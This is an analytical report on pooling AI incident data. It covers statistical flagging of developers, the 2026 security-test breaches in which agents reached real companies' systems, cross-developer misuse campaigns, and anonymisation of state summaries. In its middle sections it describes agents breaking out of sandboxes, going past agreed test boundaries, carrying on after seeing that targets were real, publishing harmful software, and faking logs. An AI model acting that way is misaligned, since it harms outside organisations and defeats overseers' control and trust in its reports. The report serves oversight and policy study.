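These methods may work for medicines but not for AI. Drug databases hold many reports of the same reaction to the same chemical, described in standard medical vocabulary. AI incidents are fewer and less alike, and coders may classify the same one differently. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can be distinct and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative. Finer categories would leave most combinations empty, while coarse ones would group a stolen password with a hijacked server.

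The sceptic has good reason for doubt, because if a coder moved one of A's five outside-access reports to another category, A's *p*-value would rise from 0.015 to 0.052. With so few reports, a real problem can also produce a weak result. Suppose that outside access truly accounts for 30% of A's incidents, three times the 10% seen among the other developers' 30 reports. With ten reports from A, Fisher's test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 15% of the time, and EMA's more lenient rule about 35%.

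Critics see a danger in the method even when the database is large. Fusaroli and co-authors warn that uncritical users may fall into apophenia, which means seeing meaningful connections between unrelated things. Cutroneo and colleagues cite an examination of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the case for a causal link, especially in their abstracts. A ratio of 5.0 next to a company's name could easily lead journalists and legislators to make the same mistake, and the ratio would be hard to withdraw if one of the reports turned out to be a duplicate.

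Defenders reply that the flags are leads to investigate, not proof against any company. After a false alarm about developer A, an official spends an afternoon reading five reports and perhaps asks the company a question. Missing a real fault does more harm. EMA found it tolerable to examine seven flags for each early warning, and a pool of AI filings would produce far fewer flags.

That reply justifies using a method that makes mistakes, but it doesn't show that a pool of 40 reports needs such a method. An official can read all 40 in a few days and will notice things that a two-by-two table leaves out, such as two agents using the same software flaw. With so few reports, the calculation is mainly useful for checking the reader's impressions. For example, five break-ins at one company are less damning if that company filed most of the pool's European reports. Shrinkage and a written rule also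 make it harder for an office to pursue a company just because it is in the headlines.

The balance would change if the pool grew to several hundred reports, because nobody could then keep every case in mind. Near misses, user complaints and, later, Article 73 reports could bring it to that size. Some incidents would still suit the method better than others. Cutroneo and colleagues find that reporting databases work best for rare, serious reactions that seldom have any cause except a drug, and poorly for common conditions such as heart disease. An agent breaking out of its test environment resembles the first kind. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot is closer to the second, because many other things may have contributed.

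Some reports should also enter the queue regardless of counts. If an agent that has escaped its developer's control injures someone, officials should investigate after the first report, even though one event can't satisfy any rule in the table of flags.

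## Telling one model's failure from a failure shared across the industry

Disproportionality analysis singles out one developer, so it helps little when similar incidents occur at several developers at once. Officials then need to know what the incidents have in common, because the remedy depends on it. If one model is at fault, its developer has to fix or withdraw it. If the developers share a faulty supplier, somebody has to repair the fault and warn the supplier's other customers. If every model of this kind tends to fail in the same way, regulators need a rule for the whole industry.

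### Three explanations and the fields that separate them

If agents from several developers break into outside systems, there are three possible explanations. The fault may lie in individual models, either because several companies build on the same faulty model or because unrelated faults happened to coincide. The incidents may have a common cause, such as a shared supplier, test environment, software package or training method. Or any capable agent given a hard task may behave this way, whoever trained it.

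Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the pooled reports.

| Reported field | Fault of one model | Common cause | Property of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The same one recurs | Several | Several |
| Evaluator (the organisation that runs the test) | Varies | The same, if the evaluator is the source | Varies |
| Scaffold (the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools) | Varies | The same, if the scaffold is the source | Varies |
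| Network configuration | Varies | The same error recurs | Varies, and includes correctly sealed systems |
| What ends the incidents | A new version of the model | A repair by the supplier | Neither |

To judge the network's role in an incident, officials need to know what access the testers meant to give the agent and what access it had. The state reporting forms have no field for the evaluator, the scaffold or the network. A shared training method is even harder to detect because developers rarely reveal how they train their models. Officials also need to know which other models went through the same test without trouble. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the model was faulty or the test was faulty and happened to affect only that model.

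### How surprising it is that four developers out of five are hit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of a certain kind of incident in a year. The chance that four or more of them have one is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.0005. If each developer's chance is 60% instead, the result is about 0.34, which is roughly 730 times higher. An official who sees four or more developers have such an incident therefore has strong evidence that the incidents are not both rare and independent.

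Incidents at four or more of the five developers are much weaker evidence that the whole class of models is prone to the failure. Suppose instead that all five use one evaluator, which makes a serious mistake in one year out of ten, and that a mistake gives each client a 90% chance of an incident. Each developer's yearly chance is then 9%, almost the same as before. But the chance that four or more have incidents is 0.1 × 0.92, or about 0.09, which is 200 times the figure for independent developers. An industry-wide weakness that gave each developer a 60% chance of an incident would make this result less than four times as likely as the shared evaluator would. An official who initially thought the shared evaluator four times as plausible as an industry-wide weakness would end up undecided.

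The problem of multiple comparisons applies here too. If there are 100 kinds of incident, all rare and independent, the chance that at least one kind affects four or more developers in a given year is about 4.5%.

### What the companies said about their tests in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their agents had got into real organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two further cases, and Meta confirmed one in the same week. Google confirmed its own on 18 September only after questions from The Wall Street Journal, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

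Most of these cases came from one evaluator, Irregular, an Israeli company that builds simulated networks for models to attack. The model has to break into an invented target and find hidden information.

| Developer | Who ran the test | How the agents got online | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | They broke out through an unknown flaw | They wanted internet access to solve the test |
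| OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | The testers had allowed it | The model went beyond the agreed boundary |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Access left open by mistake | The model took a real site for the invented one |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Access left open by mistake | An operational failure (July); misalignment as well (September) |
| Meta | Irregular | Access left open by mistake | Irregular's misconfiguration; full account promised |
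| Google | Irregular | Access left open by mistake | The model stopped; not misalignment |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* quotes a statement with Meta's explanation, and Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's. Misalignment here means that the model itself behaved in ways its developer did not want, rather than being misled by a faulty test.

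The Hugging Face case is the only one in which the agents clearly sought a way out of a sealed environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular insisted its cases involved no "sandbox escape". In July, Anthropic drew the same contrast between its own models and OpenAI's.

The British case fits neither description. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from another lab, apparently Anthropic, which has acknowledged that AISI reported an incident with its model Claude Mythos 5. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. In one of its two events,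 OpenAI's model used a credential that the other lab's agent had left in public. Incidents involving two developers' models can therefore be linked because one agent created the opportunity for another, and none of the usual report fields would record that link.

### Whether Irregular's cases had one cause

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue. She concludes that what had looked like four labs losing control of four models was mostly one problem at one supplier.

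The details support this only in part. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name that matched a real web domain, and internet access was on by mistake, so some agents attacked the real company. Anthropic, however, says that its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The name matters in only one of them. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The scenarios had the open internet connection in common.

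An official who coded all of these cases as "misconfiguration" would miss that distinction. If Irregular had changed only the invented name, the agents in the other scenarios could still have reached the internet.

The number of incidents is also unclear. Irregular counts faults when it calls the disclosures "not materially separate incidents", whereas the companies whose systems the agents entered would count break-ins. Adding up the victims from each developer's statement could count one organisation several times, since Irregular says that different models attacked the same domain. The OECD's monitor has one entry for Anthropic's part, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and a later one that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta together, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access by Major AI Models* (2026). Irregular could settle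 the total, but its report did not give one, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out.

### The same fault, but different behaviour

A common cause explains how the agents got online, but not what they did next. Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real company's security was so weak that most frontier models could have broken in. That is a reasonable point about what the models can do, but they may still differ in how readily they do it.

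The companies' accounts suggest the models differed in whether they stopped. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped once it worked out that it had entered a real company's system. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

Anthropic later tested the difference by running eight Claude models through a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest. The software that ran the exercise tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking. Still, the exercise alone is unlikely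 to explain a gap between 12% and 82%.

The same figures are also some evidence of a class-wide property, because none of the eight models scored zero. But all eight came from one developer, so they may share a weakness peculiar to Claude.

Regulators could make a similar comparison from real tests if they knew the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. In an invented example, one faulty environment produces six break-ins in 140,000 runs by developer A's models and three in 10,000 runs by developer B's. B's rate is seven times A's. If the two rates were equal, B would have three or more of the nine break-ins only about 2% of the time. The fault would be common to both, but B's models would still deserve a closer look. This calculation treats every run as independent, but Opus 4.7's four runs all attacked the same target in the same exercise, so counting them as one event would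 be safer.

### What developers found once they started looking

The incidents came to light within a few weeks of each other but happened earlier, Google's in May and the earliest of Anthropic's in January.

Most of the discoveries go back to a single search. Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the logs of its own security tests. It went through 141,006 runs, found three incidents and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and Google at about the same time, and Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. Without the Hugging Face breach, some of these incidents might never have come out. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

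More thorough searching can create the appearance of an industry-wide outbreak even when the agents behave exactly as before. In the earlier example, suppose that each of the five developers has a 60% chance of an incident every year but normally finds only one in six. Each then has a 10% chance of reporting one, and four or more developers almost never report in the same year. If all five search their logs thoroughly one year, the chance that at least four report an incident rises to 34%.

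How the cases came to light may also exaggerate Irregular's share of the problem. Irregular could warn its clients only about its own tests, so its warning would not have revealed any similar incidents that Google or Meta had with another evaluator or in their own test environments.

Anthropic has described the widest search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. It ran this search after staff gathering material for METR in August found transcripts that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. All four came from one evaluator's tests, and after such a wide search, that link is probably not just a result of where Anthropic looked. However, the search relied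 on Claude to judge the behaviour of other Claude models, and it didn't cover AISI's tests.

Disclosure dates can mislead readers about which company had the problem first. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggested that Google's cases in May might be the earliest, although Anthropic had already traced one of its own to January. A report should therefore state when the event happened, how the developer found it (routine monitoring, a search of old logs, or a warning from a supplier or victim), and how many runs the developer checked. Officials could then compare companies that had searched equally hard.

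### What a causal investigation adds

The pattern of fields can suggest which explanation is right, but testing that explanation takes an investigation. Ezell and colleagues' framework has three kinds of cause, with system and contextual factors leading to the agent's own error. A supplier's misconfiguration is a contextual factor, while a fault in one model is usually a system factor. If agents from different developers make the same error in different contexts, that suggests the cause is a property of that class of agents. Ezell and colleagues warn that the line between the system and its surroundings can be unclear, so an incident may well have both system and contextual causes.

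Further investigation can change the explanation of an incident, as Anthropic's own cases show. In July the company called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, largely because its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they wrote. An official coding the July report would have entered "misconfiguration" and might never have returned to it.

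Anthropic reached the new conclusion by replaying the incidents from chosen points with the evidence changed. When given clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went beyond the test in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before, which suggests that the confusing environment was not the whole cause. Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the harmful software by its original route. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So two models from one developer may need different corrections, even when the same supplier's fault affected both.

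The revision counted against Anthropic's own models, which makes it more credible than an excuse would be. Google's statement that Gemini was not misaligned resembles Anthropic's position in July. Nobody outside Google can test that statement, because Google did not say which version of Gemini was involved.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training, but it now thinks leaving out some exercises was a mistake that probably contributed. Those exercises rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic also suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If that is right, other developers that train the same way could have the same problem without sharing a supplier. In the pooled reports, this common cause would look like a property of the class of models.

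In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face breach, none of Anthropic's eight released models attacked the simulated site, but a version the company had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that training matters more than capability alone, at least among one developer's models.

Investigators cannot simply trust the logs, either. METR found log-faking in 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks.

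No law ensures that anyone will check whether a failure is confined to one model or shared across the industry. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, and they don't require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### What a regulator with one company's file would miss

Suppose each company had reported to a different regulator. The regulator with Google's report would read about a careless supplier and a model that stopped when it should have. The regulator with Anthropic's report would read about the same supplier and a model that explained away every sign that it was doing real damage. Each might reasonably think it understood the problem, but it would need both reports to see that the two incidents shared a fault and that the models responded differently.

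A single report can still provide a lead. In its August account, OpenAI mentions that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs, so an official who read it carefully would have known to ask about them. Anthropic's account covers several Claude models, so an official could use it to compare those models with each other but not with the rest of the industry.

Missing reports can also mislead. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, until 18 September, Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed such a lapse. An official comparing public statements in August could have concluded from this that Gemini was better behaved. But Google had known about its three cases since late July and had decided not to publish them because they had caused no damage.

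Irregular had the records that would have prevented this mistake, since its logs cover tests of several developers' models. But the reporting laws apply to developers, not to the evaluators they hire. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the company would not say whether other clients were affected.

Regulators could get part of the answer by requiring every filing to name the evaluator. If two offices each had a filing that named the evaluator Irregular, they could ask Irregular's other clients to search their logs, without either office seeing the other's narrative.

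Finding out whether a tendency is industry-wide requires putting different developers' models in the same situation. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so AISI or another testing body could replay it with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic cautions that a model continuing another model's actions may not behave as it would if it had started the task itself, so the testers would also need to run the exercise from the beginning, this time with the internet disconnected.

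## Misuse campaigns that run across several developers' models

The agents that broke into outside companies during security tests had no malicious user behind them. Spies, fraudsters and propagandists misuse AI models on purpose, and they can also influence how much of their work each developer sees. Each company may see only a few odd requests from a campaign that would alarm anyone who saw all of it.

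Operators of these campaigns give different companies' models different jobs. When a developer bans them, they open new accounts. They also split tasks into parts that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) puts many such requests in a "gray zone", because translating a text or changing some code may be innocent or part of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work among smaller sessions.

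### Actors seen at more than one developer

The most complete example is a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the apparent users were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote the conversations, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for real people the studio had hired, and an image model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. The image model's provider would have had even less evidence. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies.

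In Kenya, an operator used Claude to write political posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI told it about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform. The activity on Anthropic's platform came from a single account whose posts reached no real audience, so without that information it would probably have been a low priority for anyone.

OpenAI also recognised an actor described in a 2025 Anthropic report as the one behind an influence operation that OpenAI had shut down in 2024 and called "A2Z". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) says this suggests that the actor was using both companies' tools. The actor may instead have moved to Claude after OpenAI's ban, and the two companies would have to compare account dates to find out.

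A ban by one company may achieve little. One platform served life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and its developer built it to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected labs and government authorities, though it does not claim that the researchers intended harm. The operator was back within days, and later changed the platform so that sensitive biology requests went to more permissive models. Anthropic would then have received fewer alarming requests from the platform, although the research continued.

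Companies also run such campaigns. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of giving security problems to another American lab's model and using Claude to grade the answers, in order to train its own model. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has complained of this kind of copying since early 2025, and that Google published a threat report on it in 2026.

OpenAI describes the use of several models as a growing trend, and its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, gives a Chinese influence operator as another example. The published cases don't show how common the practice is, because the companies chose which ones to publish, and Anthropic calls its own notable rather than typical. The second model's role is often inferred. For example, a Russian propaganda network asked ChatGPT for video prompts that seemed meant for other companies' tools, but OpenAI could not confirm which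 tools the network used.

### What Anthropic claimed about GTG-1002

The best-known misuse case of this period involved only one developer's model, according to the public account. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation, labelled GTG-1002, that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and claimed that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the work.

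Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that some outsiders doubted the 90% figure. Others objected that they could not check Anthropic's claims. Reports on break-ins normally list indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other defenders can search for in their own records. Anthropic's report left them out, as the security researcher Toby Murray explains in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". BleepingComputer sent Anthropic technical questions and got no answers.

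Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This answers Beaumont's criticism only for those partners. A developer without an agreement could not search its logs to see whether the same group had also used its models, and an independent researcher could not test the attribution. The critics showed that the public evidence was thin but did not show that the campaign never happened. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives indicators for many of its cases, though the company still sent some details of the dating apps only to Apple and Google.

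### Matching accounts at two developers

Investigators connect accounts at different companies by comparing their infrastructure, payment details, hours of activity and targets. Sometimes one detail is nearly enough to make the connection. For example, OpenAI found that somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an e-mail address that outside researchers had reportedly linked to phishing messages. More often, investigators have to combine weaker clues, which they can do with the method for finding duplicate filings (see "Finding the same event filed in several places").

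In an invented example, developer A flags 200 suspicious accounts in a quarter, developer B flags 150, and 15 of the 30,000 possible pairs have the same operator. A random pair then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing an operator.

| Shared indicator | Agrees, same operator | Agrees, different operators | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 |
| Same unusual set of targets | 0.40 | 0.002 | 200 |
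| Same working hours | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |

If a pair shares an address and working hours, the odds become 300 × 4 ÷ 2,000 = 0.6, a probability of about 38%. If the targets also match, the probability rises to about 99%.

The result depends heavily on who else uses the address. Many operators buy access through resellers that pass on the traffic of unrelated customers. Anthropic found that one account relayed requests for more than a dozen customers, and that a pool of accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If unrelated operators share the address 5% of the time, its factor falls from 300 to 6. The address and working hours together then give a probability of about 1%, and all three indicators give about 71%.

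Some attackers use keys stolen from a developer's paying customers, so their requests appear under the customer's name. If companies shared a list of account holders to ban, the customer could lose access to several models at once. Investigators therefore need to match the attacker's traces and check who owns the account before anyone acts.

### What a combined timeline adds

Once investigators accept a match, they can put the events in order. In this invented example, each row comes from one developer's security team.

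| Date | Developer | Activity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A | An account gathers public information about 12 hospital suppliers | None |
| 9 March | B | An account drafts e-mails that imitate a hospital's purchasing office | Ban |
| 11 March | B | A new account with the same payment details continues the work | Ban |
| 12 March | C | An account asks for help sorting a large file of a supplier's customer records | None |

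A and C had no reason to act, and B could believe that its second ban had ended the matter. Together, the records suggest that somebody chose the targets, approached them and stole data from at least one, and that the operator went to C the day after B's last ban. If the file that C's model sorted belonged to one of the 12 suppliers on A's list, investigators would know whom to warn, and that a tip from B on 9 March might have led A to the list of targets before the theft.

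The joined record should count as one campaign with four accounts. If each company reported separately, a regulator might count two incidents, both at B, and conclude that B had the worst misuse problem, even though B was the only developer that detected any of the misuse.

### Which indicators reach regulators

The reports that companies must file contain almost none of the information needed for this kind of matching. The table compares the California and New York forms with the information a developer's security team may hold.

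| Indicator | State filing | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | No field | Network addresses and linked accounts |
| Payment | No field | Payment details for paid accounts |
| Timing | Date of the incident | Time of each request |
| Targets | Only if the short statement mentions them | Only if the user revealed them |

A security team's records also have gaps, because developers agree not to keep the content of some business customers' requests. The biology platform used such an agreement to hide what its users were asking.

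Most campaigns would never produce a filing. California's law took effect after GTG-1002, but a similar operation today would probably fall outside it, because nobody has reported that GTG-1002 caused deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion. It might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice, if the code covers attacks by a model's users on other organisations. Misuse cases also far outnumber filings. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cyber misuse.

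Incident monitors don't supply the missing information. The AI Incident Database has an entry on GTG-1002 and copies of the news stories that questioned it, but those stories could not include indicators that Anthropic had not published.

### Existing exchanges and the developers outside them

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The developers' information-sharing agreement runs through the Forum, but it isn't clear how much of the exchange described above went through it. Anthropic refers to "industry partners" and "other AI labs" without mentioning the Forum, and the tip about Kenya may have gone directly from one security team to another.

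Developers also work with organisations outside the industry. OpenAI and Meta have exchanged information about scam centres, and a tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic has given information to government authorities in several cases. In established industries such as banking, companies exchange indicators of attacks through information sharing and analysis centres. These centres could give developers information from the victims of attacks, which developers rarely see.

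None of the Forum's six companies is Chinese, and the operators they ban can still use Chinese models. A group that OpenAI banned for phishing had also been researching how to automate its work with DeepSeek. Cooperation with Chinese developers looks unlikely while Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and others of using fake accounts to copy Claude.

Open-weight models leave a wider gap, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where no provider keeps logs or can ban them. An engineer used Claude to help build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the engineer's work with Claude but did not affect the system, which was already in use. Even if every developer pooled its records, this part of a campaign would be missing from them unless the operator had also used a monitored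 model.

### Privacy and competition law

In the EU, e-mail and network addresses usually count as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for sharing them with a competitor. Preventing fraud and protecting networks can provide one, but the company must weigh them against the user's rights. Sharing the content of conversations is harder to justify than sharing an address, and a false match makes the intrusion on the user's privacy worse.

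Competition law matters because the companies exchanging information are rivals. If they agreed to refuse certain customers, those customers could accuse them of a boycott. The risk is smaller if they share evidence and each decides alone whom to ban.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and some lawsuits when they share technical indicators to counter cyber threats, provided they first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. This protection suits a case like GTG-1002, but fake political posts and deceptive dating profiles may not threaten computer systems, and the Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. Congress also let the Act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies cannot assume it will stay in force.

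### Company sharing or regulators' pooling

Direct sharing between companies is clearly better than reporting to a regulator for stopping a campaign. The biology platform's operator returned within days, while California gives a developer 15 days to report even an incident that qualifies. Security teams have the indicators, can search their logs for them immediately, and can close accounts. A regulator that received the same data would have to send it back to the developers before anyone acted on it, and would meanwhile hold a lot of personal information.

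Voluntary sharing has weaknesses that a regulator could correct. A company may keep quiet about a campaign that its safeguards missed, and firms outside the group learn nothing. The companies also choose which accusations to publish, sometimes against competitors, and the dispute over GTG-1002 showed that outsiders may be unable to check them. An authority with access to the evidence could confirm an attribution without publishing the indicators. Police and intelligence agencies can also pursue the operator, whereas a developer can only close accounts.

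Regulators could learn something useful without collecting indicators by asking each developer every quarter how many campaigns it had disrupted, how many it had found through another company's tip, and how long those had been running. If tips repeatedly exposed operations that had run for months on one developer's model, that developer's detection would need attention. Members of a voluntary exchange have little reason to disclose this about themselves.

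## Publishing totals without identifying the developer

California and New York will each summarise the filings they receive in an annual report. For most outsiders, these summaries will be the only official account of what frontier developers reported. Both laws require the summaries to be anonymised, which is difficult when only a few companies file.

### The two annual reports

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. According to Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, the Office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from publishing. Embarrassment to a developer isn't a reason to omit a number, so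 a company that wanted one removed for that reason would have to argue that the number identifies it. The section doesn't define "anonymized", so an official could claim that deleting the names is enough.

New York's first report is due from 1 January 2028, with the same exclusions. The New York State Senate's *Reporting*, the official text, also requires the report to include any changes to the law that the office recommends and any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office can explain incidents as well as count them.

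Neither law explicitly requires publication. California's Office must "transmit" its report to the Legislature and the Governor, and New York's must send its report to the governor and senior legislators. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says, however, that the new office will "publish an annual report on AI safety". California keeps a public register of reports to the Legislature, with space to link each one. An August 2026 copy of the register's entry for this report, the State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the January due date but no report. Neither state appeared to have issued a report by early December.

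The first counts will probably be very small. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 notes that amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. In September, Governor Newsom asked for ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reprints the resulting recommendations, which include expanded incident reporting. If legislators agree, later reports will count events that the first one left out.

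### Identifying a company without its name

Re-identification means working out which company data published without names came from. The list of possible companies is short, and it is easy to compile because large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks on their websites. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited estimates that only a few models exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, though it expected other major labs to cross it soon.

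In this invented example, five developers make 11 filings in a year. California publishes the first three columns of figures below, and the Office keeps the last column in its files.

| Ground for filing | Internal use | Other use | Total | Who filed (confidential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, with injury | 0 | 1 | 1 | C |
| Loss of control, with injury | 1 | 3 | 4 | Internal: D. Other: A, B, C |
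| Deception of the developer | 4 | 2 | 6 | Internal: A (three), B. Other: B, E |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 11 | |

Readers can match a count to the news. Newspapers have reported that thieves stole C's model and used it to attack a clinic, injuring a patient. Readers will assume that the one theft in the table is C's. If the report also sorts incidents by cause and lists that theft under "insider", they learn that an insider was involved, which C never disclosed.

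Readers can also match a total to the wrong event. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach and said the company had given too little detail about dozens of other incidents. Readers of the January report will look for that breach. But the state has said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, so a single incident in the table could belong to another company, and readers would blame OpenAI for it.

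A developer can subtract its own filings from a published total to learn about its rivals' filings. B knows that it made one of the four filings about deception during internal use, so its rivals made three. If C, D and E have publicly said that they filed none, B knows that all three are A's. A member of the public could not do this calculation, but a competitor has the most to gain from it.

Subtracting one state's total from another's can reveal how many incidents a developer reported. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Suppose five developers report to California, and all but one, E, also report every incident to New York because E does no business there. If California publishes a total of six deception cases and New York publishes five, the extra case must be E's, even though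 neither state published developers' names.

Subtracting one state's total from the other's could first work well in January 2028, because California's second report and New York's first should both cover roughly 2027. The match won't be exact, since each state counts the incidents it has reviewed and one office may work faster. A developer that switched to a federal reporting standard could also create a gap, since only New York is guaranteed copies of its reports. ZwillGen notes that California's Attorney General must produce a separate annual report from January 2027. If it covers some of the same events, outsiders will have another total to subtract.

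### Hiding the small counts

Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, usually in tables about people or businesses. Their simplest protection is to withhold any count below a chosen number, called the minimum cell size, though they often still publish zeros. With a minimum of three, California would hide the two single incidents, the two deception cases, and the total for theft.

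A reader can quickly recover the hidden numbers by subtraction. Loss of control has a total of 4 and a visible count of 3, so the hidden count is 1. Deception has a total of 6 and a visible count of 4, so the hidden count is 2. The column for other use totals 6, so the number of thefts in it is 6 − 3 − 2 = 1.

Secondary suppression means hiding further numbers to prevent such subtraction. The Office might remove the 4 for internal deception and the total for loss of control, so that every row and column with a gap has at least two. But a reader who notices that the Office prints its zeros knows that each gap is at least 1, and only one set of numbers then fits the totals. The Office therefore also has to hide the 3. Six sets of numbers then fit, but the only one of the six detailed counts still published is a zero.

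Secondary suppression protects the cells inside a table but not its row and column totals, so developer B can still subtract its own two filings from the six cases of deception, and anyone can compare California's totals with New York's.

A minimum size also does not account for who contributed to a count. A dominance rule withholds a count when one company filed more than a set share of the cases, such as 70%. The count of four internal deception cases meets the minimum of three but fails the dominance rule because A filed three of them. The count of two other deception cases passes the dominance rule because B and E filed one each, but if it were published, either company could subtract its own case and learn that one rival had exactly one. The Office would need both rules, which together withhold every detailed count except the 3 and the 0 before any secondary suppression.

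### Wider categories and later publication

The Office could merge categories instead of leaving gaps. Combining theft with loss of control, and dropping the split between internal and other use, gives two totals, 5 and 6. Both pass the minimum, and no company dominates either. But the reader no longer learns whether models deceived their developers during internal use, the kind of incident outsiders are least able to discover.

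If California published the table two years late, the numbers would stay the same and a reader could still search old newspapers for the theft at C. By then, though, C would probably have closed the security gap and retired the model, so identification would do less damage.

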